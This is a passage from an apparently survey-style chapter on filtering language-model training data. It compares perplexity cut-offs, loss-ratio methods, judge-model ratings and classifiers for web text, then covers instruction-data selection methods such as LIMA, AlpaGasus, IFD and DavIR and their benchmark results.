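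### Keeping the middle

If the most predictable pages include boilerplate and the least predictable include garbage, a filter might do better to drop both. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Less is More*. They started with 7.6 billion tokens from a 2022 Common Crawl snapshot, from which rules had already removed repetitive and toxic pages, and cut them into passages of 2,048 tokens. They used large neural networks as scoring models, each of which ranked the passages by perplexity. They then kept the 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of passages with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection. Every model trained on a total of 33 billion tokens, so smaller selections were repeated more often.

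The trained models were tested by their perplexity on other pages from the same snapshot. With a 52-billion-parameter scoring model, training on the middle 50 percent of passages by perplexity gave a result 0.97 percent better than training on everything, and training on the middle 30 percent gave a result 0.80 percent better. Training on the lowest-perplexity passages gave the worst results, and larger scoring models made those results worse still. The best result with the 52-billion-parameter scorer was 2.2 percent better than the best with a 124-million-parameter scorer. Trained models with 1.5 billion parameters improved by up to 1.5 percent over no pruning, though random pruning also did surprisingly well.

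These gains are small, since a 0.97 percent drop in perplexity is about 0.014 bits per token. But they do mean the models got better at imitating the pool, because the test pages came from the same lightly cleaned source as the training pages. As with Nait Saada and colleagues' damaged text, such gains are possible only because real training is imperfect.

Marion and colleagues' evidence that easy passages make poor training data is stronger than their explanation of why. *SynthCoder* (2025), a report on a code-completion model, gives a plausible reason for removing text at both ends of the perplexity range, although it concerns training after pretraining. It says that text with very low perplexity holds what the model already knows, and text with very high perplexity contains a larger share of errors. The developers discarded the 5 percent with the lowest perplexity and the 5 percent with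 the highest.

The best perplexity range to keep also depends on the corpus. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes an experiment in which filtering with a small scoring model worked best when it kept high-perplexity text from the Pile but medium-perplexity text from Dolma, another open corpus. The Pile includes many specialist sources, so perhaps a larger share of its high-perplexity text is worth learning.

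Seo and colleagues compared filters that each kept half of 6.3 billion tokens of Dolma. Their perplexity filter dropped the passages whose perplexity was farthest from the median. The table shows how their 1.5-billion-parameter models scored on 20 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | All benchmarks | Symbolic problems | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
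| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | none |
| FastText classifier | 7.09 | 11.93 | 3.6 hours |
| Perplexity, middle half | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU hours |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 0.25 hours |

Perplexity filtering improved the average score but did the most harm on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, where models trained on unfiltered text did best. Seo and colleagues suggest that the filters removed small but useful amounts of mathematics and code, which a model trained mostly on ordinary prose predicts poorly. The ranking of the filters is less certain than the drop on symbolic problems, because all the scores are low and the classifier slightly beat perplexity filtering with models of 137 million parameters. The drop on symbolic problems appeared at both model sizes.

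Their own proposal, the token-frequency filter, ignores context and uses only how common each token is in the corpus. It computes the average and spread of these frequencies for each passage, then discards the passages whose average or spread is farthest from the median. The most extreme 10 percent of passages by average frequency and the most extreme 10 percent by perplexity overlapped by nearly half. A perplexity filter therefore partly detects an unusual mix of common and rare words.

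Seo and colleagues also mixed Chinese Wikipedia pages into the English corpus. When the Chinese text was 1 percent as large as the English, the frequency filter flagged nearly all of it as noise. Above 20 percent, it flagged Chinese no more often than expected by chance. They consider this an advantage, because a model cannot learn a language from a handful of pages. It also means that whether the filter flags a page depends on how many similar pages are in the corpus.

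### How the scoring model decides the result

A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, so changing the model changes which pages pass the filter. Marion and colleagues found that filtering with a scorer trained on Wikipedia led to better models than filtering with one of the same size trained on Common Crawl, by 0.69 percent when each used its best setting. The *SynthCoder* developers built a separate filtered corpus for each family of models because different models give the same sample different scores.

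A filter's ranking depends on the kind of scorer as well as its training text. *AboutMe* sorted websites into 50 topics and compared how various filters ranked the topics by average score. Perplexity under a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia was meant to measure closeness to Wikipedia, but it ranked the topics more like fastText's language identifier, which tested whether a page was in English, than like a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia. Its rank correlation was 0.86 with the language identifier and 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier, where 1 means identical order.

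The mathematics of the two scores suggests why. The classifier ranks pages by the likelihood ratio r(x) = p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). Perplexity uses only the numerator, averaged over the N tokens of the page:

log₂ perplexity(x) = −(1/N) log₂ p_HQ(x).

Without the denominator, the score doesn't specifically reward the features that distinguish Wikipedia from the rest of the web. Smooth English prose on any subject scores fairly well. Lists of product names score badly, and *AboutMe* found many such lists among the pages that scored low on English identification.

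### Comparing losses instead

One remedy is to put the denominator back. Kim, Ha and colleagues do this cheaply in *Rethinking KenLM*, which pairs a 5-gram model trained on good text with another trained on bad text. If one model has learned the trusted set and the other the pool, the difference between their losses per token is

(1/N) [log₂ p_HQ(x) − log₂ p_LQ(x)] = (1/N) log₂ r(x),

which is the classifier's ratio again, averaged over the length of the page. Much of the cost of a rare word cancels. Suppose that a model of the general web needs an average of 12 bits per word for the sentence about grouting and 6 for the one about Ohio. The Wikipedia model needed 14 and 4, a gap of 10 bits between the sentences. The differences are −2 and +2, a gap of only 4.

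*CoLoR-Filter* (2024) uses this idea to select training data for a chosen task. It compares the losses of two small auxiliary models, one tuned on examples of the task, and keeps the documents whose loss the tuning reduced most. Results were still improving when the filter kept only one document in 64. The paper leaves open whether ignoring the diversity of the selected text would hurt a general-purpose model.

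Other methods make the comparison during training, selecting text on which the model still does much worse than a reference model trained on trusted data. *BLADE* (2026) points out that a fixed reference becomes less useful as the model improves, and so updates the reference periodically to match the model.

In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) instead use the losses of many existing models to find text associated with high benchmark scores. They collected the losses of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 web domains, along with the models' benchmark scores. A domain ranks high if models that predict its pages well also tend to do well on the benchmarks. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognize pages from the top domains. In later preregistered experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their classifier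 beat DCLM's when both selected from a raw pool, but it brought no benefit on a pool that others had already filtered heavily.

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to single documents in *Predictive Data Selection*. They paired six Llama models of different sizes and scored each document by the share of the 15 pairs in which the model with the better benchmark average also had the lower loss on that document. They scored 900,000 documents and trained a fastText classifier on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When the method kept 10 percent of the data to train one-billion-parameter models, it beat random selection by an average of 3.1 percentage points over 15 benchmarks. A CCNet-style filter that kept low-perplexity pages did about as well as random selection on most tasks.

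That comparison is evidence against using plain perplexity to predict test scores, but the newer methods have drawbacks too. They score data using benchmark results, so they select for Xie's third sense of quality, usefulness on chosen tasks, and have the same gaps as the benchmarks. Shum and colleagues also had to use a single model family, because mixing families added so much noise that the selected data did no better than randomly chosen data.

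### Where plain cut-offs survive

Developers of large English corpora have mostly moved away from perplexity cut-offs. *Dolma* (2024) uses hand-written rules instead of model-based filters. Under CCNet's labels, 21.9 percent of its documents were high quality, 28.5 percent medium and 49.6 percent low, and applying the rules did not change these shares. The junk-removal rules evidently select on different properties from CCNet's score, which measures resemblance to Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* cleans its web data with address blocklists, similar rules and an English filter.

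Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) report in *Nemotron-CC* that a standard set of rules plus a 5-gram perplexity filter removed 18.1 percent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality. They apply these filters only to text that their own classifiers rate as low quality, and found that this did not hurt accuracy. The 18.1 percent figure does not show how much good text the perplexity filter alone discards, because it includes text removed by the rules and because the classifier's rating is also a proxy for quality.

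Perplexity cut-offs are still used for smaller languages and for catching damaged text. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) describes a corpus whose developers removed pages that a classifier rated low, then dropped every document above a perplexity threshold to catch extraction errors and garbled characters that the earlier filters had missed. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that CCNet's models worked well for finding badly scanned documents, with a threshold set by hand for each collection. For the Thai corpus *Mangosteen* (2025), the developers used perplexity to check their length limits and found that pages of 21 to 170 words were about as unpredictable as the unfiltered text.

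Choosing the threshold takes judgment. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which covers machine-written training text in Indian languages, sets it at the 80th percentile of perplexity on a validation set of clean samples, so one in five of those samples fails. The developers inspected the results and raised the threshold for languages where the filter was rejecting good text.

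## Language models as judges of web text

A judge model is a large language model that receives a page along with written instructions, called a prompt, and returns a rating. Developers who use one have to put into words what makes a page good, which perplexity scores and classifiers trained on trusted sources don't require. Running a judge model over trillions of tokens costs too much for most projects, so developers usually collect its ratings on a sample of pages and train a small classifier to predict them.

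### FineWeb-Edu's two stages

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, rate 460,000 randomly chosen web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Their prompt uses a cumulative score, in which a page earns one point for "some basic information relevant to educational topics", even if it also carries advertisements. A third point requires the page to be coherent and to introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula". A fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style", as in a textbook chapter or tutorial. The fifth is for outstanding pages with detailed reasoning and no complex or off-topic content. The model writes a justification of at most 100 words, followed by the score.

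The team tried several formats and found this additive one worked best. It lets the judge check one criterion at a time instead of choosing a grade outright. They aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge to keep the judge from favoring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A clear school lesson on photosynthesis should therefore outscore a research article on the subject. Several criteria concern presentation, and a disorganized page with an incoherent style should get no more than two points. None of the criteria covers whether the page is correct.

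For the second stage, the team took an existing embedding model, which, like sBert, turns a text into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression to predict the judge's rating from those numbers. They trained it on 410,000 of the ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. With a cut-off of 3, the resulting classifier reached an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the classifier's accepted pages that the judge also accepted and the share of the judge's accepted pages that the classifier also accepted. Because the team treated the judge's ratings as the truth, the score measures how closely the classifier matches the judge, not whether the judge picked out good pages. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with the classifier took 6,000 GPU hours.

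Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off by training models on data filtered at several settings. A cut-off of 3 gave the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as a cut-off of 3. Even so, when Su and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter models on the two versions, both averaged 53.2 over ten tests. The model trained on the stricter version did better on a hard set of science questions (48.0 against 44.7) and worse on HellaSwag (70.7 against 75.4).

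Models of 1.7 billion parameters scored higher on school-like tests when trained on FineWeb-Edu than on unfiltered FineWeb. Accuracy rose from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on the ARC science questions. The models were also better at predicting a collection of academic papers (perplexity fell from 12.2 to 10.2) but worse at predicting Common Crawl text (perplexity rose from 14.5 to 18.3). FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among a new model's data sources, along with FineMath, a mathematical counterpart whose classifier learned from a million rated pages.

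### Other ways to question a judge

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes Ask-LLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a passage contains "informative signal for pre-training a large-language model". The prompt adds that such a passage should be well formatted, include some usable knowledge of the world and contain nothing harmful. The passage's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes", which allows a fine-grained ranking without a scoring rubric. The method doesn't train a smaller classifier to copy the judge, so the judge has to run on every passage. To reduce the computation, the team used judges as small as 60 million parameters, and even the smallest beat most other selection methods.

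Ask-LLM was meant to correct mistakes that perplexity filters make. In the team's examples, those filters accepted questions without answers and endlessly repeated phrases, and rejected a detailed account of an art installation in Manchester, probably because it combined words in unusual ways. The researchers kept different fractions of C4, a web dataset of 184 billion tokens, and trained every model on 524 billion tokens in total. Models trained on Ask-LLM's selections consistently outperformed models trained on the full dataset, even when the filter had removed 90 percent of the data. At that setting, the models must have been trained on the same text about 28 times.

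Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare texts in pairs instead of grading them one by one because they had found it better at comparing. On ten documents that the researchers had ranked by writing style, its pairwise choices had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, where 1 means identical order, while its individual grades from 1 to 10 had a correlation of 0.61. For the full method, they wrote four prompts, asking which text had the better writing style, more facts and trivia, more educational value, or a greater need for expertise. GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs under each prompt, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders because language models tend to favor one position.

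A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into ratings. If texts A and B have ratings s_A and s_B, the probability that the judge prefers B is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)).

If two documents have equal ratings, the judge is equally likely to choose either, and if one is rated 2 points higher, the judge has an 88 percent chance of choosing it. Wettig and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to assign the ratings that best fit the judge's choices, then used it to rate 260 billion tokens of text. They drew documents at random with probability proportional to e^(s/τ) instead of applying a cut-off. Here s is the document's rating and τ is a parameter called the temperature. A τ close to zero keeps only the highest-rated documents, and at a very large τ the ratings have almost no effect. They scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1, so at τ =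 2 a document one standard deviation above average is about 1.65 times as likely to be drawn first as an average one.

In one experiment, sampling documents for educational value at τ = 2 raised average accuracy on ten tests by 1.8 points over random selection, almost as much as training on 50 percent more random text. Keeping only the top-rated documents raised accuracy by the same amount, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary held-out text, raising perplexity from 8.96 to 10.59. The gentler selection at τ = 2 lowered perplexity slightly, to 8.91.

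In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to help write the criteria. They collected documents in the top and bottom 2 percent by perplexity from various sources and asked the model what made them unusual. After several revisions they had 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality and topic focus, plus an overall score. GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each, for $13,858, and they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reproduce its ratings. Although the criteria came from explanations of perplexity, the ratings correlated only weakly with it. Models trained on documents with an overall score of 5 beat models trained on 50 percent more randomly selected text.

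Peng and colleagues returned to grading single documents, partly because comparing every pair of N documents takes N(N − 1) comparisons. But QuRating needed only 250,000 pairs per prompt to train a model that could then rate any document alone. Peng and colleagues' stronger objection is that even people struggle to choose between documents of similar quality, and that a filter should accept all those that are good enough.

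### Judges against simple classifiers

*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, compares filters by training one-billion-parameter models on the text each filter selects. The scores below are averages over the benchmark's main set of tests.

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 27.5 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier (OpenHermes and ELI5) | 30.2 |

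The language-model judge helped, but the DCLM classifier, which counts words and word pairs, helped more. Even the perplexity filter did slightly better than the judge, contrary to what Sachdeva and colleagues had found. The two results are hard to reconcile in detail because Sachdeva and colleagues used models with a different design and scored them on 111 tasks after further training. The DCLM classifier also depends partly on a large model, since GPT-4 wrote most of one of its two sources of positive examples.

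With seven-billion-parameter models and 280 billion training tokens, *DataComp-LM* reports 48.9 for DCLM's dataset and 41.9 for FineWeb-Edu, but the datasets also differ in text extraction and deduplication. Su and colleagues applied both classifiers to the same 13 Common Crawl snapshots and trained eight-billion-parameter models on the results. FineWeb-Edu's classifier averaged 59.0 over nine tests and DCLM's 58.4, while DCLM's was ahead on MMLU, 56.0 to 55.4. On this evidence, a judge's ratings give no clear advantage over a well-chosen set of positive examples.

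Models trained on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier and by DCLM's reach similar test scores, though the two classifiers choose mostly different pages. Su and colleagues found that, of the pages in one snapshot that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1 percent passed both, while 35.4 percent passed only FineWeb-Edu's and 54.4 percent only DCLM's. If both classifiers measured the same underlying quality fairly accurately, they should agree far more often.

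Su and colleagues used this disagreement to find more text for their own dataset, Nemotron-CC. They had two judge models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B, rate the pages that Penedo and colleagues had used, trained a classifier on each set of ratings, and added DCLM's classifier as a third. Each classifier sorted the pool into 20 equal bands, and every page received the highest band that any of the three gave it. The combination labeled 25 percent of tokens as high quality, against 8 to 14 percent for the single classifiers, and matched or slightly beat them on average test scores. However, a worthless page can be labeled high quality if just one classifier rates it highly.

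### A chain of proxies

*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which describes a filter that removes bad lines from within pages, argues that language models "assess text quality directly", unlike rules about line length or keywords. A two-stage filter assesses quality less directly. Developers want text that is useful for training, but they give the language model a description of such text, for example FineWeb-Edu's account of educational value. The model judges pages by its own interpretation of that description, and a small classifier then approximates the model's judgments. The score that decides whether a page is kept is therefore several proxies away from what the developers want.

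A description of quality can sound sensible and still be a poor guide to which text is useful for training. Selecting for writing style, surely part of what most readers mean by quality, raised test scores by only 0.1 points in Wettig and colleagues' experiments. The judge's ratings can also fail to match the description. The same researchers found that some documents rated highly for educational value were about schools and universities but taught the reader nothing. Their judge rated English Wikipedia pages above those in other languages, although they had instructed it to ignore language.

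Published checks found high agreement between language-model judges and people, but they used easy cases. Wettig and colleagues chose documents with clear differences in quality and found agreement above 97 percent on three criteria and 92 percent on facts and trivia. Peng and colleagues' figure of over 95 percent comes from 20 documents, ten rated high and ten rated low beforehand. These tests included few pages near a filter's cut-off, where decisions are difficult.

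The small classifier trained to copy the judge's ratings adds its own errors. Peng and colleagues' classifier matched GPT-4's exact rating about 80 percent of the time, and FineWeb-Edu's reached an F1 score of 82 percent. A better classifier would remove only these added errors, and would reproduce the judge's mistakes more exactly. Errors from any source can lift a page above the cut-off, so a strict filter selects for them, as the regressional form of Goodhart's law predicts.

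Su and colleagues warn that quality labels are "not necessarily aligned" with how well the trained model performs, so they tested their 20 score bands by training on them. For each band, they took an eight-billion-parameter model that was 70 percent of the way through pretraining and continued for 50 billion tokens, with about a third of the text coming from that band. They then grouped the bands into five quality levels by average performance on nine tests. This checks the classifiers' scores against the text's measured effect on the model, but it misses any effects the nine tests don't cover.

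### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz shows how much the small classifiers respond to presentation. They had Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model, rewrite the 100,000 FineWeb pages as Wikipedia articles, with instructions to add nothing and stay within 10 percent of the original length. The three classifiers were FineWeb-Edu's and the two that Su and colleagues had trained on judges' ratings.

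| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts rewritten pages that passed although their originals had scored 2 or worse. These numbers are large compared with the share of FineWeb's tokens that a filter normally keeps, about 9 percent. The scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed least on average, but it did worst at the top of the scale, still letting through about 1 percent of the rewritten pages with a cut-off of 4. The three results are not fully independent, because all three classifiers use the same embedding model.

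Some individual pages' scores changed much more than the averages. A customer's note about a cup of chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after Qwen rewrote it as an encyclopedic account of "a notable cup of tea". A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku went from about 0 to 1.79. A page describing a classroom exercise on binary code, which already scored 4.17, hardly changed. Scores also changed a lot in some of the 26 subject areas. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median of the originals.

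Students graded pages under FineWeb-Edu's prompt, which helps to show whether the fault lay with the judge or with the classifier trained to copy it. On pages picked because their scores were easily changed, the students' grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the judge that Penedo and colleagues had used. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that much of the problem starts with the judge. But the average gap doesn't show whether the judge's generosity varies with style, and that variation causes the harm. If the judge were 0.77 points too generous to every page, developers could raise the cut-off and keep the same pages as with a stricter judge.

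The rewriting experiment shows that presentation affects the scores, but it is less clear that this is a mistake. Qwen may have made some pages easier to follow, and FineWeb-Edu's prompt explicitly rewards clear and organized writing. Su and colleagues' results suggest that the new style can also improve training. When they replaced low-quality pages with versions rewritten in Wikipedia style, their models' average test score rose from 52.5 to 54.0, though accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suspect the rewriting introduced some misinformation.

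Several experiments could separate style from substance. Researchers could keep the Wikipedia style but corrupt the content, by swapping dates or reversing explanations, and see whether the scores fall. They could have Qwen rewrite the pages as clearly, but in the voice of a personal blog. They could also ask human graders to rate both versions of each page without knowing which was which, and train models on the newly admitted pages to see whether those pages help. A related test of code filters suggests that corrupted content would often pass. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public filtering pipeline passed 93.6 percent of code samples from a service that deliberately generates faulty material, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. That pipeline relied on rules, however, and a judge model might notice more.

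### Machine-written pages

The rewritten pages also differed from the originals in being written by a language model, so some of the rise in scores may come from a preference for the fluent, orderly prose of chatbots, regardless of the Wikipedia format. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it has no pages that people rewrote in Wikipedia style or that Qwen rewrote in another style.

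The question matters more as machine-written text spreads. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, combined two detectors, corrected for the errors of each, and estimated that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, measured whole sites instead and classed 20.9 percent of those archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, which they consider a lower bound. They counted only pages that had passed Dolma's rule-based quality filter, so such rules evidently let through a good deal of machine-written text.

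No published study appears to have measured whether judge-based filters accept machine-written pages more often than comparable human-written ones. The closest evidence is indirect. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that the share of FineWeb tokens scoring at least 3 on FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since. Machine-written text could have caused the rise, but so could a change in which sites the web archive behind FineWeb collected, and the study did not test either explanation.

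A filter for educational value probably rejects many machine-written pages because of their subject. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text less common on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites, and He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites more often sell goods or services. Before chatbots became common, resemblance to machine-written text was also a sign of poor quality. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) reports that programs trained to detect machine-written text were good at finding low-quality pages, many of them machine translations, pages from essay farms or pages written to attract search engines.

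Even a moderate preference for or against machine-written pages would change the training text considerably. Suppose 24 percent of the pages in a pool are machine-written. If a filter accepts them at twice the rate of human pages, they make up 39 percent of what it keeps, and at half the rate they make up 14 percent. Researchers could measure the real rates by running existing classifiers on human and machine-written pages matched by topic and length. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation assumes that people produced the behavior a model learns to copy. If a filter favors machine-written pages, the resulting model will imitate people less and earlier models more.

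## Filtering instruction data

A pretrained model continues a text in whatever way its corpus makes likely, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers change this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by imitation, using the next-token loss, but from far less text. An instruction dataset may hold a few thousand examples, compared with the trillions of tokens that may pass a web filter, and each example shows the model how to address a user.

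Datasets this small can determine how a model answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. None of the examples was a conversation, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After they added 30 conversations, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. After they added six examples with formatting requirements, the model could write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although the data contained no marketing plans. They propose a "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a filter on instruction data mostly selects for style, and even a slight preference for lists or long answers will show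 in the model's replies.

### Choosing a thousand examples by hand

LIMA took 400 of its 1,000 training examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The team wrote the other 200. They wanted varied requests but uniform responses, in the style of a helpful AI assistant. From Stack Exchange they accepted only top answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. They removed links from the remaining answers but kept lists and code. They avoided most of Reddit because its voters often reward jokes.

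In April 2023, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 requests, and in 43 percent of cases they rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better. The LIMA team tested the filters by tuning seven-billion-parameter models on 2,000 filtered or 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers and having ChatGPT grade the models' responses from 1 to 6. Filtering raised the grade by about half a point. But under the grading prompt, only responses "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists" could get the top mark. A filter for long answers probably favors answers with lists, so part of the half point may reflect formatting.

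### Ratings from a judge model

Curating by hand is laborious, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT instead. They filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples with responses from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. They prompted ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and then explain the score. The explanation therefore couldn't inform the score, as it can with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, which asks for the reasons first. They kept the 9,229 examples (18 percent) that scored at least 4.5.

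They tuned LLaMA models on the selection and on all of Alpaca, then had GPT-4 compare the answers to 730 test requests. The model tuned on the selection did better on all four test sets, and it also did better than a model tuned on 9,000 random examples. A looser cut-off of 4, which kept 39,000 examples, did about as well as the full dataset. On MMLU, which GPT-4 does not grade, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 with the selection, 40.9 with all of Alpaca and 36.9 with the random examples. ChatGPT's selection was therefore better than a random one, but the discarded examples were of some use. The filter also removed 88 percent of the programming examples, compared with 82 percent overall, and the model gained no advantage in coding.

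Much of the benefit probably came from removing errors, since text-davinci-003 got many answers wrong. When the team filtered a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses, training on the selected quarter gave an advantage on only two of the four test sets.

### Scores from the model's own losses

Other methods need no outside judge, because they score examples by the losses of the model that developers intend to tune. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed the Instruction-Following Difficulty, or IFD. For a request Q and a response A,

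IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A),

where L(A | Q) is the average loss per token on the response when the model has seen the request, and L(A) is the average loss when it has not. Suppose that a request asks the model to correct the spelling in a sentence. The right response nearly copies the request, so the loss might fall from 3 bits per token to 0.6, for a score of 0.2. A request for a story about a lighthouse leaves almost everything open, and the loss might fall only to 2.7, for a score of 0.9. The method keeps the highest scores, on the theory that these requests are the hardest to follow. It drops scores above 1, because a request that makes its own response harder to predict probably doesn't match it.

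The team briefly tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000 varied examples from the Alpaca dataset, then used it to score the rest. A model trained on the top-scoring 5 percent had a win rate of 34.7 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 26.5 percent for the original Alpaca model. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. On MMLU, the new model was less accurate than the original, scoring 36.5 percent compared with 41.7 percent.

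Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DavIR*, compare losses before and after training. They tune the base model on the whole dataset to obtain a reference model, and then score each example by

S = (L_base − L_ref) / L_base,

the share of the original loss that tuning removed. Without the division, the score mostly tracks length. On Alpaca, with the small model Gemma-2B, its rank correlation with the number of tokens was 0.75. Dividing by L_base reduced this to 0.30.

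The numerator explains the method's full name, data selection via implicit reward. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of better and worse responses, a model that has moved away from its base implies a reward

r = β (L_base − L),

where β is a constant, so that responses whose loss has fallen most have the highest reward. In DavIR's case the reference model has learned from the dataset and not from anyone's preferences. Its implied reward favors examples that fit what the dataset as a whole teaches.

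DavIR claims in its abstract that training on 6 percent of Alpaca beats training on the full dataset for both LLaMA and Gemma models. With LLaMA, training on 3,000 selected examples did give better answers, as judged by GPT-4 and by people who ranked 100 answers blind. The paper's AlpacaEval win rates for Gemma-2B are less favorable.

| Examples used | Random choice | Chosen by DavIR |
|---|---|---|
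| 3,000 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| 5,000 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| 6,000 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 17.6 | 19.7 |
| All 52,000 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

At 3,000 examples, the selection performed barely better than chance and far worse than the full dataset, which it overtook only at 6,000 examples, or 12 percent of the data. The method also did not clearly improve results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of training examples.

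### Long answers and random draws

A simple baseline casts doubt on the early successes. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model to one tuned on LIMA's hand-picked examples in 46.3 percent of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3 percent. PaLM-2 also favored the model tuned on long responses. ChatGPT had given most of those examples a score of only 3.5, well below AlpaGasus's cut-off. On Evol-Instruct, whose responses are better than Alpaca's, selecting by a judge's scores did slightly better than selecting by length, with AlpacaEval scores of 4.3 and 4.1.

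The other baseline is a random draw. A random subset has roughly the same distribution as the pool, so a selection method has to beat one to show that its choices helped. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, using four datasets and four benchmarks. They compared random draws with ChatGPT ratings, IFD, the longest responses and DEITA, which trains a scorer to imitate ChatGPT's ratings and avoids examples similar to those already selected. Only DEITA beat random selection consistently on AlpacaEval. IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from one dataset and the worst for choosing 10,000 from it. Computing IFD for all of Alpaca cost about $111 in rented hardware, while tuning on all of Alpaca cost $16.

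The ranking of the methods also depended on the benchmark. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. At the largest budget, the methods that did well on IFEval tended to do worse on AlpacaEval.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods, including IFD, on larger pools. These were OpenHermes 2.5, which has a million examples, and 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. The paper used each method to choose 10,000 examples for Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and compared the results with five random draws on mathematics, reasoning, code, knowledge and IFEval. No method was significantly better than random, as the smallest p-value was 0.30 and the usual threshold is 0.05. With only five draws to compare against, the test could have missed modest gains, but several methods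 did worse than every random draw. For example, Llama3 averaged 48.7 with IFD's choices from OpenHermes and between 51.6 and 54.0 with the random ones.

Selecting long examples from clusters of similar ones worked better for Llama3, which reached 56.2. No judge model graded these tests, so a judge's bias toward length can't fully explain the advantage of long examples. For Qwen2, the same rule did no better than random selection.

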